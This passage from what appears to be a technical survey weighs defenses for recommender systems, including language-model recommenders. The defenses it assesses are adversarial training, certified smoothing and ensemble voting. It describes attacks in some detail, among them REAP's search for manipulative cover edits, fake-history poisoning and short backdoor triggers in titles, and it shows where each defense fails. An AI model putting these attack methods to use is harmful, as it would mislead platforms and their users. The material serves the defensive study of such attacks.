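Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the loss on each text as written. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the most harmful version of the text:

$$\min_\Theta \sum_{(X,Y)}\ \max_{X'\in A(X)} L_\Theta(X',Y).$$

Here *L* is the fine-tuning loss, and *A*(*X*) is the set of alterations the model should withstand, such as replacing up to three words in a title. The developer finds the alteration that most harms the current model, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on it, and repeats both steps.

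If the alterations are changes of words, finding the worst one takes a search. Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024), in *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, describe the search from the seller's side. Their attack fine-tunes a text generator to write fluent descriptions that also minimize

$$\sum_u \max\bigl(s_{\max}(u)-s(u,i)+m,\ 0\bigr),$$

where *s*(*u*, *i*) is the target item's score for user *u*, *s*-max is the highest score of any item for that user, and *m* is a margin. If a user's top item scores 0.9, the target scores 0.4 and the margin is 0.1, that user adds 0.6 to the loss. Oh and colleagues point out that a platform could use the attack to test its own recommender. It could also add the rewritten descriptions to its training data.

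Searching over words is slow. The word-swapping attack runs the model on about 104 variants per title, so attacking 10,000 titles takes about a million runs. The developer would have to repeat the search as the model's weights change.

Another method, which takes less computation, alters the vectors that represent a language model's input tokens. Because these vectors can change by any amount, the gradient *g* of the loss gives the direction that raises the loss fastest. The developer adds the perturbation δ = ε*g*/‖*g*‖, where ε sets its length. If *g* is (3, 4) and ε is 0.1, δ is (0.06, 0.08). In their review of defenses for general language models, Ning and colleagues describe ALUM, which trains on such perturbations.

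Sellers can only edit text, though, and the perturbed vectors usually match no actual words. Replacing one word with another may also move a vector much further than ε. A larger ε would cover more replacements, but it would also cover words with quite different meanings, which the model needs to tell apart.

Developers of older recommenders have used vector perturbations for years. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) traces the approach to a 2018 method called APR, which adds the loss on perturbed vectors to the ordinary loss. According to *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020), APR reduced the harm from single-step perturbations by up to 88%. *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders* (2020) describes AMR, which applies the same idea to the image features a recommender uses.

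To save computation, AMR perturbs only the extracted features during training. Its protection failed when the attack altered the images themselves. In one test in *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023), an accuracy measure for AMR fell from 0.31 on clean images to 0.01 under a single-step attack and to 0 under a multi-step attack.

### Strong results against small perturbations

UAT-MC is a method of this kind for recommenders that use both images and text. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Band Together*, developed it to defend against attacks that alter an item after training. The developer cannot know which item a seller will promote, so UAT-MC perturbs every item it trains on. For each user, the perturbation lowers the score of an item the user chose and raises the score of one they did not. The model then learns to rank the two correctly despite the perturbation.

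UAT-MC also coordinates the perturbations of images and text. Xian and colleagues found that different users had the most influence on the two perturbations, so the combined attack was weaker than it could have been. UAT-MC therefore rewards perturbations whose image and text gradients point in similar directions, which gives the model a harder attack to train on.

On Amazon clothing data, the strongest attack raised the share of users with an unpopular target in their top 50 from 0.036% to 1.44%. With UAT-MC, the share rose from 0.030% to 0.038%, but it rose to 0.31% when UAT-MC was used without its coordination. Protection was weaker on baby products, where the share rose from 0.62% to 1.54%. NDCG@10 fell by 13% on clothing and 6% on baby products.

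These attacks changed the text and image vectors directly, by at most about a tenth of their length, and UAT-MC had trained on the same kind of perturbation. The test shows that training can protect a ranker against small changes in its vectors, but not how far a real title edit moves them.

### Why poisoned training data need a different method

Adversarial training assumes that the answer *Y* is correct and only the prompt may be wrong. In fine-tuning poisoning, the answer is false too. If a fake user "chose" the attacker's cap, adversarial training teaches the model to recommend the cap even when the rest of the prompt changes, which could make the poison more effective.

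*VENOMREC* (2026) tested attacks through 0.1% of the users of a language-model recommender that reads text and images. Fake histories alone, without changes to any item, put a target item in the top 20 for 27% of test users, compared with none before the attack. Adding coordinated changes to the target's text and image raised this to 72%. A recommender that had learned to ignore every change to an item's content could therefore still be vulnerable to fake histories.

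Developers can reduce the influence of bad examples by giving suspicious users less weight, as LoRec does, or by trimming, which drops the examples with the highest loss during training. Both methods depend on a signal that separates fake users from honest ones.

That signal may be missing. In the AlignPoison study, Zhang and colleagues ran an older fraud detector at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest users. It caught between 0% and 1.2% of the fake users, no better than flagging users at random. A weighting method based on this detector would leave nearly all the poison at full weight. The study did not test LoRec, whose detector also uses item titles and might do better.

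High loss is also an unreliable sign of poisoning. Honest customers with unusual tastes have high losses, and so do the first buyers of a new item. Backdoor examples, however, soon have low losses because one simple rule fits them all. When BadRec's trigger worked almost every time, the recommender was still wrong on half of the ordinary inputs, so trimming at that stage would mostly remove honest examples. Trimming would have to happen before the model learned the trigger.

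Worst-group training divides the examples into groups and minimizes the loss of the group on which the model performs worst. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this a standard tool for improving accuracy on low-performing groups. A softer version includes all groups but gives more weight to those with higher losses.

Worst-group training gives more weight to groups with higher loss, which helps honest minorities but can also help an attacker. Suppose the weights are proportional to exp(loss), and two equally large groups have losses of 0.5 and 2.0. The second group gets 82% of the weight, so the recommender learns to serve it better if it consists of customers with rare tastes, but the defense amplifies the attack if it consists of fake users. Trimming removes these high-loss examples instead, so a developer who can't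 tell which ones are fake has no safe choice between the two methods.

### The few trials on language-model recommenders

No published study appears to have adversarially trained a language-model recommender and then measured a promotion attack against it. The AlignPoison study left systematic testing of defenses out of scope. *VENOMREC* tested one history filter and two text-cleaning methods, and the target stayed in the top 20 for at least 64% of users. It did not test robust training. P-Scanner uses adversarial training only for its separate scanner.

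In *Does LLM Focus on the Right Words?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used worst-group training to fine-tune language-model recommenders. They found that ordinary fine-tuning made the models rely too much on the fixed words of the prompt. Before fine-tuning, the task description and the user's history influenced the answers about equally. Afterward, the task description had 4.7 times as much influence as the history in data on toys and 6.6 times as much in data on clothing. About 80% of the top recommendations came from the 20% of items whose titles best fitted the prompt's fixed words.

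GDRT hides the user's history and measures how easily the model can still predict each token of the right answer. It groups tokens by this measure and gives more weight to groups with higher losses, so the model gains less from guessing without the history. NDCG@10 rose by 24% on average.

The researchers warn that the original bias rewards clickbait titles, so GDRT might also weaken some textual attacks. They did not test it against an attacker. If an attacker's items have titles that are hard to predict without the history, GDRT could give the fake examples extra weight.

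*Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) comes close to adversarial training over words. It fine-tunes language-model recommenders on prompts with varied instructions, formats and small changes to the platform's own wording, while keeping the histories and the way of representing items the same. This may stop a model from depending on one template, but it does not prepare the model for a seller who rewrites a title to gain exposure.

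### A test with edits that creators can make

In *Beyond Covers and Titles*, Wang and colleagues ran the large test on short videos using MicroLens-100K, a dataset with 100,000 users and 19,738 videos. They treated 1,000 of the videos as new uploads with no interactions. A frozen vision-language encoder converts the cover, the words on it, the title and the video frames into vectors, and a small trained network combines these into one vector per video. The ranker scores each video by the inner product of this vector with one computed from the user's last 20 videos.

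The attack, called REAP, changes only what a creator can edit without changing the video:

1. A language model reads titles that are popular with a target group, such as gaming fans, and proposes short captions for the cover.
2. REAP samples 120 combinations of captions, stickers, colors, crops and hashtags.
3. It puts each edited upload through simulated compression, resizing and cropping, and checks how much its rank improves for 500 users of the target group.
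4. It keeps the best combination and uses 80 more queries to adjust details such as the caption's size and position.

The researchers then measured the gain on 1,000 other users from the same group. They chose groups with no connection to the video, so an edit could not raise the video's rank by describing it better. On the undefended ranker, an edited video rose by 29.2 percentile points on average, or about 5,800 places.

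Little of this gain came from appealing to the targeted groups in particular, since the video also rose by 24.6 points for users outside them. The ranker seems to overreward certain visible edits regardless of their meaning, which suggests that training could correct the fault.

### The strategic-training loss

Wang and colleagues designed strategic training to give robust training its best chance. They prepared 12 REAP edits for each of 8,000 combinations of an established video and an unrelated group of users. Every three passes through the data, the current model picks the edit that most raises each video's average score in its group. Training then minimizes

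$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{inv}}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}.$$

The recommendation loss, 𝓛-rec, is the ordinary loss for predicting a user's next video. Without it, the model could resist every edit by giving all videos the same score.

The invariance loss, 𝓛-inv, measures how much the worst edit *a*\* changes video *i*'s average score among the users *U* in a group:

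$$\mathcal L_{\text{inv}}=\mathbb E\left|\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\bigl(s(u,a^*(i))-s(u,i)\bigr)\right|.$$

The expectation is over the combinations of videos and groups. An edit that raises or lowers the average score by 0.3 adds 0.3 to the loss.

The improvement loss, 𝓛-imp, keeps the ranker responsive to real changes. Its main part is

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\max\bigl(0,\ \mu-\langle \bar h,\ z(C,V^+)-z(C,V)\rangle\bigr)\Bigr].$$

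Here *z* is the video's vector, *C* is its cover and title, and *V* is its original footage. In *V*⁺, half the footage comes from a video popular with the target group, whose average user vector is *h̄*. The loss is zero only if the new footage raises the video's score for the average user by at least μ, which was 0.1. A smaller part of the improvement loss penalizes the ranker if a random frame used as the cover scores better than a representative one.

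### Why the penalty must work in both directions

Penalizing only edits that raise a video's score may not be enough, even though those are the edits an attacker wants. The invariance loss would then use max(0, change) instead of the absolute value, so an edit that lowered the score would add nothing to the loss.

Every edited cover in the invariance training is an attempt at manipulation, so the ranker can satisfy the one-sided penalty by learning to detect editing and lower the video's score. Under this version of adversarial training, an honest video lost 40 points for repeating its own title on its cover. Tests on new attacks don't reveal this flaw. When the attacks used keywords and fonts absent from training, REAP's average gain was −22.7 points, meaning that the attack backfired.

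The two-sided penalty removes this shortcut because marking an edited video down also raises the loss. With this penalty, the video lost 6.7 points after the same honest edit, less than it lost without any defense. Wang and colleagues tested only this one honest edit, and others, such as adding subtitles or adjusting colors, might have a different effect.

Another plausible penalty compared the relative scores of users in the group before and after an edit. It failed because it missed increases shared equally by all users. If three users' scores rise from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, their relative scores under a softmax do not change, so the penalty is zero even though the video has risen for everyone. In one version of the ranker, this penalty left a gain of 24.2 points, compared with 14.8 for the two-sided penalty.

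### Robustness and recommendation quality

The table compares the defenses on the ranker that reads both packaging (the cover and title) and frames. Training on random edits has the same purpose as strategic training but does not pick the most harmful edit. NDCG@10 covers established videos only. The last column gives the share of cases in which the new video a user commented on appeared in that user's top 100.

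| Training method | Average gain, points | Target-group users with the video in their top 500 | NDCG@10 | New videos found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 29.2 | 1.6% → 12.8% | 0.0475 | 11.3% |
| Random edits | 23.3 | 1.4% → 6.1% | 0.0463 | 11.5% |
| UAT-MC | 16.5 | 1.1% → 3.4% | 0.0413 | 14.2% |
| Strategic training | 16.4 | 1.5% → 3.7% | 0.0409 | 11.4% |
| AMR | 2.4 | 1.5% → 1.7% | 0.0304 | 14.9% |

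Strategic training and UAT-MC each removed a little under half of the average gain and reduced NDCG@10 by 13% to 14%. AMR removed nearly all of the gain but reduced NDCG@10 by 36%. The result for strategic training ranged from 13.3 to 19.6 points across training runs, so the experiment does not show whether it performs differently from UAT-MC.

The average gain understates how well the defenses work against an attacker who needs views, because moving a video from the 90th percentile to the 60th brings few views if users only see the top few hundred videos. Without a defense, the attack put the video in the top 500 for another 11.2% of users. Strategic training cut that increase by 80%, to 2.2 percentage points.

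The quality loss also does not extend to new videos. UAT-MC and AMR both made the ranker better at finding them, probably because they made it rely less on packaging and more on frames. Wang and colleagues found that packaging helps to rank established videos but makes the ranking of new ones worse, and their Evidence-First Ranking separates new from established videos. A platform could similarly use a robust ranker only for new uploads and keep its ordinary ranker for everything else. Established videos would then remain open to manipulation, as would established products if a shop did the same.

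### Edits that were absent from training

The test with held-back keywords and fonts also shows whether strategic training had merely memorized REAP's edits. Strategic training reduced the gain from 17.9 points without a defense to 10.0, again by 44%. UAT-MC left a gain of 19.5 points, so it failed to reduce the gain, as AMR had in the same test.

Changing the keywords and fonts should not have raised the gain against AMR from 2.4 to 18.9 points, because AMR never trains on captions or hashtags and all of REAP's edits are equally new to it. This comparison may have used weaker versions of AMR and UAT-MC, which the researchers trained for a simpler ranker with a fifth of the perturbation size. Those versions left about 30 points of a 32-point gain even against the original attack. However, the appendix indicates that the main experiments used the stronger setting. Until the discrepancy is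 explained, the test is stronger evidence that strategic training carries over to new edits than that AMR and UAT-MC do not.

The new keywords and fonts also came from the same kinds of edits as before. The test did not include a creator who invents a different kind of edit after seeing how the defense works.

### Cases in which robustness cost little

Two results from Wang and colleagues count against their conclusion that a ranker that reads packaging can't become insensitive to it without becoming a worse recommender.

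A hybrid ranker adds a learned vector for each established video to the vector computed from the video's content. Strategic training reduced the attack's gain on this ranker from 20.5 points to 4.8. NDCG@10 fell by 1%, from 0.0530 to 0.0524, and the share of new videos found fell from 13.4% to 12.8%. The learned vectors probably preserve information from users' behavior about established videos, so the ranker loses less accuracy when it relies less on their packaging.

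The other result comes from halving λ₁, the penalty on the original ranker, from 2 to 1. The remaining gain was 17.2 points, hardly different from 16.4, and NDCG@10 was 0.0455, a loss of 4% instead of 14%. The study reports λ₁ = 2 because the researchers selected the strongest defense whose quality stayed close to that of a simpler, less accurate ranker. A platform would probably choose λ₁ = 1.

The loss in ranking quality is not always small. With CLIP, a different vision-language encoder, strategic training reduced the gain from 33.8 to 17.9 points and lowered NDCG@10 by 20%. The researchers did not report results for the hybrid ranker with CLIP.

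### Which results should carry over to language models

The case for a two-sided penalty should also apply to language-model recommenders, because it depends on the loss rather than the type of model. A recommender fine-tuned to reject manipulated titles could just as easily learn to score all edited titles lower. Developers should therefore include honest rewrites in both training and testing. The penalty is easiest to apply when the model identifies each candidate by a letter, because editing a title then leaves the answer token unchanged.

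The hybrid result is also promising for recommenders such as LLaRA that combine titles with learned item vectors. Strategic training might make LLaRA less sensitive to a title's wording while the vectors preserve its accuracy on established items. This would not help if fake histories had already corrupted the vectors.

Computation is a larger obstacle for language models. Strategic training compares 96,000 edited videos for groups of 1,000 users. The short-video ranker computes one vector per edited video and compares it with an average user vector. Many language-model recommenders read a user's history and the candidate items together, so the same comparison could take up to 96 million model runs. Using 1,000 listings, with 12 edits and 20 users for each, would reduce this to 240,000 runs, but the training would cover far fewer cases.

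Language-model recommenders may also lack other evidence. The short-video ranker could still use the frames when it became less sensitive to packaging, but a recommender that reads only titles and descriptions gets all its information about a new product from the seller. If it learns to ignore changes in that text, it may also ignore a correction from "shoes" to "waterproof hiking boots", which should change who sees the product. Verified specifications or product photos could supply that evidence, though a dishonest seller can alter photos too.

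None of the short-video results apply to fine-tuning poisoning, because the researchers trained on clean interactions and assumed that a creator could not add false ones. A language-model recommender trained in the same way would still need a defense against fake interaction histories.

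## Proofs for recommenders that vote over altered inputs

A platform can run a recommender on many altered copies of its input, take a vote among the answers, and prove a limit on how far any attacker could shift that vote. Such a proof covers a small number of fake users in the training data or, for item text, usually changes to one or two words of a title. No published study appears to have proved either kind of limit for a language-model recommender, so the evidence comes from text classifiers, web search and conventional recommenders.

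### Hiding most of a title

Suppose a recommender predicts, yes or no, whether a user will like an item whose title has *n* words. To smooth the recommender, the platform makes many copies of the title, keeping *k* randomly chosen words in each and masking the rest. The recommender answers once per copy, and the platform takes the majority answer.

Now a seller replaces *d* of the words. A copy looks exactly as it did before if none of its *k* visible words is one of the replaced ones, and the recommender then gives the same answer, as long as the platform turns off randomness in its output. Only the other copies can change their votes. The share of yes votes therefore moves by at most

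$$\Delta = 1-\frac{\binom{n-d}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

A 12-word title has 220 possible copies that show only three of its words. Any given word is hidden in 165 of them, so replacing one word can change at most 25% of the votes, and a yes is safe if it has more than 75%. Only 120 copies hide both of two given words, so two replacements can change up to 45.5% of the votes, and a safe yes needs more than 95.5%. Three replacements can change up to 62%, which is enough to overturn even a unanimous vote.

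In a promotion attack, the seller tries to change the recommender's decision from no to yes. If 10% of the altered copies vote yes, replacing one word can raise this share to at most 35%, so the item is still not recommended. Replacing two words could raise it to 55.5%, a majority.

Showing fewer words strengthens the guarantee, as the table shows for the same title.

| Visible words per copy | Votes that one replaced word can move | Most replaced words that a unanimous vote withstands |
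|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 5 |
| 2 | 17% | 3 |
| 3 | 25% | 2 |
| 4 | 33% | 1 |
| 6 | 50% | 0 |

Masking leaves the recommender with less information. *MaskPure* (2024) reports that RanMASK, an earlier method that smooths text classifiers by masking words, sorted news articles by topic with 96.2% accuracy when 40% of the words were masked and 91.1% when 90% were masked. The median number of word changes it tolerated rose from one to five. The topic of a news article is often clear from a few words, but three words from a product title may not even show what the product is.

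### Sampling error, inserted words and ranked lists

With 220 possible copies, the platform can run them all. A 40-word description with ten visible words has about 848 million, so the platform has to sample them and allow for sampling error. If 78 of 100 sampled copies vote yes, the true share could plausibly be as low as 70%, which is too low to certify against a replacement that moves 25% of the votes. If 780 of 1,000 vote yes, the lower limit is about 76%, which is high enough. These limits hold with 95% confidence, so a platform that issues thousands of certificates needs a higher confidence level for each one.

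The derivation assumes that the title keeps its length, so it does not cover inserted words. If a seller adds a word, every masked copy gains a position, and none is guaranteed to stay the same.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, solve this by deleting words instead of masking them. A copy that happens to lose the added word is then one that the original title could also have produced. If the method deletes each word with probability *q* and the winning answer has a share μ of the votes, a majority vote withstands

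$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(1.5-\mu)}{\ln q}\right\rfloor$$

edits, where an edit replaces, inserts or deletes one word. With *q* = 0.75, a 12-word title keeps three words on average, and a unanimous vote withstands two edits, the same number as with masking.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection, where an attacker edits the bytes of a program. The detector was provably correct on 91% of files against any 128 edits. With a majority vote, that guarantee requires deleting more than 99% of each file. Programs are long enough to stay recognizable at that rate, but a 12-word title would usually end up empty. *AdaptDel* (2025) lets the deletion rate depend on the length of the input, so short texts can lose a smaller share of their words than long ones, though they still have few words to lose.

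Ranked lists are harder still, because each item must be compared with its competitors. If the recommender reads all candidates in one prompt, new words in one title can add votes to that item and take votes from the item in tenth place. The gap between the two must then exceed 2Δ, which is 0.5 for one replaced word and 0.91 for two. If the recommender scores each item separately, the tenth item's score stays the same, and a gap of Δ is enough. Even that gap is hard to reach in a large catalogue, where neighboring items often have nearly equal scores.

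### CluCERT

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, adapted smoothing to language models that a defender can only query. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance, and CluCERT keeps a fixed number of them.
2. CluCERT makes 1,000 copies. In each one, it replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms instead of masking them.
3. It converts the copies into vectors, groups similar ones and keeps only the largest group, which should exclude copies whose meaning has drifted.
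4. The language model answers for each remaining copy, and the majority decides.

The table gives the average number of word changes reported as safe for each method, with GPT-3.5 as the model. SelfDenoise is an earlier method in which a language model fills in the masked words. All three methods used the word-selection step.

| Task | RanMASK | SelfDenoise | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
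| Topic of a news article | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| Math word problem | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

CluCERT processed 1,000 copies of an input about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, mainly because looking up synonyms is faster than asking a language model for them. The model still has to run on up to 1,000 copies.

The reported numbers are estimates because the bound depends on an unproved assumption about how well the synonyms recover the original meaning. Wang and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which represents how often the answer changes when a replaced word is visible. Setting γ = 1 gives the bound derived above. They instead set γ to the winning answer's share of the votes, assuming that the model's answer is roughly independent of whether a copy shows a replaced word, even though an attacker chooses words because they affect the answer.

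This can fail, for example, with a 12-word title when each copy shows three of the words. Suppose the recommender rejects a phone in 154 of the 220 copies, or 70%, including all 55 that show the word "refurbished". Under the assumption, replacing one word could lower this share by only 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175, to 52.5%, so the rejection would count as safe. But if the seller replaces "refurbished" with "genuine" and the recommender then accepts all 55 copies, the rejections fall to 99, or 45%, and the platform recommends the phone.

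The synonyms also weaken the proof because CluCERT chooses them based on the word being replaced. If an attacker has changed that word, its synonyms change too, and the copy no longer matches the one made from the original text, but the proof treats the two copies as identical. *MaskPure* also follows RanMASK in setting a factor like γ to the vote share, so the figures for those two methods are estimates as well.

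CluCERT can still be useful as an ordinary defense. In tests on news articles with the open model Vicuna, the typo attack DeepWordBug succeeded in 26.9% of cases against CluCERT and 42.6% against RanMASK.

### Certified rankings in web search

Researchers have certified rankers that order web pages for a search query. In *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call a top-ten list certified if no page outside it can enter through synonym swaps.

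CertDR replaces every word of a page with a random choice from a set of similar words, and averages the relevance scores of many copies made this way. If the sets for a word and its synonym overlap by 95%, swapping one for the other changes the distribution of copies by 5%, so the average score moves by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Swapping *d* such words moves it by at most 1 − 0.95^*d*, which is 0.46 for all 12 words of a title. The certificate can therefore cover a change to every word, but only if each new word is on the defender's list of synonyms. It does not cover an added sentence or a false claim.

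CertDR certifies a top-ten list if the gap between the tenth and eleventh scores exceeds the largest possible shift. With the language model BERT as the ranker, it certified the top result for 15.5% of 200 queries, the top ten for 3%, and the top 20 for none. Part of the difficulty was sampling error, which was 0.086 with 1,000 copies per page and could easily exceed the gap in scores between neighboring pages.

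The smoothed ranker was also less accurate. Its MRR@10, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant page, fell from 0.44 to 0.36, or to 0.23 when Wu and colleagues did not train the ranker on altered pages. A platform would probably have to fine-tune its recommender on altered titles too.

A certified top ten also leaves the rest of the ranking unprotected. Within the certified lists, a word-swapping attack still raised the rank of 40% of the pages it altered. A seller may benefit from moving from 80th to 15th place if customers scroll past the top ten.

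In *RobustMask*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) certified the top ten for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR, by masking words and taking a vote on which of two texts is more relevant. Ranking quality fell by only 1% to 2%. They also report certifying more than 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to as much as 30% of a text.

Such large changes are difficult to cover with a majority vote. If 30% of the words are changed, a copy that shows two words contains no changed words only 49% of the time, so the bound derived above would allow only one visible word per copy. The result therefore probably depends on very heavy masking or on a finer estimate of how much the changed words matter.

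Both methods could in principle work for a recommender if the user's history replaced the search query. This would be simplest for a design like TALLRec, which judges one item at a time.

### Sellers who may rewrite everything

A guarantee for two changed words would cover the swaps of "Size" for "Waist" and "Beginner" for "Beginning" in the guitar title, if the seller changed nothing else. It would not cover TextSimu's rewrite of a soap listing, which grew from 40 words to more than 100. Withstanding 60 edits requires a deletion rate of about 98.9% even when the vote is unanimous, and that rate leaves less than half a word of a 40-word listing on average. If a seller replaces every word, no copy stays the same, so Δ is 1 and the guarantee offers no protection.

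The guarantee also needs an original text to compare with, and a new listing has none. For a new listing, the guarantee implies only that a slightly different listing would have had the same result. A seller with an existing listing could change two words a week and replace a 12-word title in six weeks. The platform could prevent this by measuring every edit against a version it had approved, but honest sellers would then also need approval for a substantial rewrite.

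Some small edits should change the recommendations. Changing "men's" to "women's" in a shoe listing replaces one word and should get the shoes recommended to different customers. If a vote is lopsided enough to withstand any single-word replacement, this correction won't change the result either.

*SMSR* (2026) applies the same counting argument to agents that retrieve notes from a stored memory. It counts whole notes rather than words, so a completely rewritten note is one change. A recommender could treat the items in a user's history this way. If each copy showed four of 20 items, one rewritten title could change at most 20% of the votes. This would come with a proof, unlike RETURN's vote among repaired histories. It would not help with a rewritten candidate, because the recommender has to read that item's text in every copy.

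### Why smoothing does not repair a poisoned model

Smoothing compares a model's answers to two versions of a text without checking whether either answer is right. After an attack with fake histories, such as AlignPoison, the recommender may vote for the target item on nearly every altered copy of the input. The certificate would then show that small edits to the input cannot change that recommendation.

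Smoothing weakens a short trigger. If a merchant appends "5v" to a 12-word title and each copy keeps three of the 13 words, the trigger appears in only 23% of the copies, too few to decide the vote on their own. But the merchant can repeat the trigger until most copies contain it, or shorten the rest of the title. The backdoor also remains in the model. Limiting what a recommender learns from fake users requires a vote among models trained on different data.

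### Voting among recommenders trained on different users

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains many recommenders, each on a random sample of users. Each recommender votes for one item for every user in its sample, and PORE recommends to each user the ten items with the most votes. If there are few fake users, many samples contain none, so an attacker cannot influence the recommenders trained on them.

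Suppose a platform has *n* genuine users and each sample contains *s* users. Among the samples that include a particular customer, the share without any of *e* fake users is

$$a=\frac{\binom{n-1}{s-1}}{\binom{n-1+e}{s-1}}.$$

An item with a share *v* of the votes before the attack therefore keeps a share of at least *av*. The attacker controls a share of at most 1 − *a*, whatever the fake users choose.

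With the 6,040 users of the film dataset MovieLens-1M and samples of 500, five fake users leave 65% of the relevant samples clean. Suppose a customer's ten recommended films have 30%, 15%, 10%, 7%, 5%, 4%, 3%, 2%, 2% and 2% of the votes, and no other film has more than 1%. The third film keeps at least 6.5% of the votes from clean samples. To leave fewer than three of the original films in the list, the attacker would have to lift eight other films to at least that level. The attacker controls 35% of the votes, or 4.4% for each of the eight, and the clean samples add at most 0.65% to each. The eight films can't all get beyond about 5%, so at least three of the original films stay in the list.

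The same calculation gives these guarantees for other numbers of fake users:

| Fake users | Share of all users | Clean samples | Original films certain to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 92% | 6 of 10 |
| 5 | 0.08% | 65% | 3 of 10 |
| 10 | 0.17% | 42% | 1 of 10 |
| 20 | 0.33% | 18% | 0 of 10 |

Training on samples did little harm to quality in Jia and colleagues' experiments. With a common item-similarity method and samples of 1,000 users, 26.3% of recommended films appeared in users' held-out ratings, compared with 27.0% for a single recommender trained on everyone. With another method, BPR, sampling raised the share from 32.4% to 36.3%.

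Calculating PORE's guarantee requires votes from data without fake users, which a real platform may not have. The proof also covers only how many of the original items remain recommended, and Jia and colleagues leave promotion attacks for future work. In the example, one fake user could control up to 8% of the votes. If all of these went to one target film, which the proof does not rule out, that film would rank fourth while six of the original films remained recommended.

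A similar argument could prove a limit on promotion if the samples were smaller. With samples of 100 users, one fake user could control at most 1.6% of the votes. If the vote shares stayed the same, a film that started with no votes could not overtake the tenth film, which would keep 1.97%. But recommenders trained on so few users might be less accurate or agree less often.

### Votes among fine-tuned language models

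Language-model recommenders may suit this defense better than conventional recommenders do, because they can learn from little data, as TALLRec did. Sample size matters because most samples must contain no fake users. On a large platform, this limits a sample to about 690 users if 0.1% of all users are fake, 68 if 1% are, and 34 if 2% are. *IndirectAD* (2025) raised the exposure of target items in conventional recommenders with 0.05% fake users, a share that would allow samples of nearly 1,400 users.

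Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, developed a version for fine-tuned language models that does cover targeted attacks. Their method splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, and fine-tunes one model on each, so an attacker who alters one example affects only one model's vote. The proof does not require clean training data.

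Suppose 100 such models vote on four candidates, and the shirt gets 55 votes, the bag 30, the pants 10 and the attacker's cap 5. Moving 12 votes from the shirt to the bag leaves the shirt ahead by 43 to 42, so the attacker must corrupt 13 models to change the winner. Making the cap win outright takes 26, because with 25 it would only tie with the shirt and the bag at 30 votes each. The guarantee against the cap winning is therefore twice as strong as the guarantee against any change of winner.

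This proof applies to recommenders that name a candidate by a single letter. Titles that span several tokens need a more complex proof because each token influences the next. In tests on general language models, Ghitu and Wicker certified an agent's choice of software tools against changes to up to 0.5% of the training data. Splitting the data also reduced the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

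To use the method against fake users, a platform should put all of a user's examples in the same shard. Otherwise, one account with ten training examples could corrupt ten models.

Training is affordable with separate shards because each example is used to train only one recommender. PORE's random samples overlap, and most of its experiments used 100,000 recommenders. If one fine-tuning run took ten minutes on a GPU that cost $2 an hour, 100,000 runs would take about 16,700 GPU-hours and cost about $33,000. On its largest dataset, PORE used only 1,000 recommenders, which would cost about $330 under the same assumptions. With LoRA, storage would be a minor expense.

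Serving the recommendations would cost far more. With 1,000 models, each recommendation takes 1,000 model runs, so giving a million users one recommendation a day would take a billion runs. If a GPU completed 50 runs a second, this would take about 5,600 GPU-hours and cost $11,000 a day. With 100 shards the cost would be about $1,100, but the vote could never withstand more than 49 fake users. A platform could also save money by computing the recommendations once a week and storing them, but it would then react more slowly to what users do. Ghitu and Wicker call the delay in producing answers an open problem. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduced the delay but weakened the guarantee.

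Splitting the data by user does not protect against altered item text in the training data. The users who clicked on a popular item are spread over all the shards, so one edit to its title can influence every model in the vote. Splitting by item would confine the edit to one shard, but the platform would have to break up most users' histories because they contain items from several shards.

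## Proofs for recommenders that limit the influence of item text

Smoothing offers no protection against a seller who rewrites a whole listing. A platform can get a guarantee for that case by capping the amount that item text adds to each score at a small value. The cap holds for every possible title, but the rest of the score must come from evidence that the seller cannot easily change.

In *Beyond Covers and Titles*, Wang and colleagues limit the influence of item text on the ranking of new short videos with a method called Evidence-First Ranking. On their main dataset, the method cut an attack's average gain from 29.2 percentile points to 5.4 and ranked new videos more accurately. The accuracy benefit disappeared on a second dataset.

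### Scoring a new video from its frames

Evidence-First Ranking separates what a creator claims about a video from what the video shows. The claims are the cover image, the words on it, and the title with its hashtags. The evidence is 16 frames spread over the whole video. A text detector finds words in the frames and fills those areas with a blurred background, so a creator cannot avoid the cap by moving a caption from the cover into the video.

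A frozen vision-language encoder turns each frame into a vector. The ranker averages these vectors, weighting each frame by its share of the video's duration, and a small trained network turns the average into a vector *ẑ*ᵢ of length 1. The user's viewing history gives another vector of length 1, *h*(*u*). The score of a new video *i* is

$$s(u,i)=\langle h(u),\hat z_i\rangle+\gamma\,w(C_i,V_i)\,\langle h(u),r(C_i)\rangle.$$

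The first term measures how well the frames, *V*ᵢ, fit the user. The second adds the influence of the claims, *C*ᵢ. A second network turns the claims into a vector *r*, which the ranker rescales so that its length is at most 1. The gate *w* is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on how closely the claims match the frames. It is meant to suppress claims that don't match, such as a video-game caption on a cooking video. The platform chooses the cap, γ.

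### Why no title can exceed the cap

The inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. For any claims at all, therefore,

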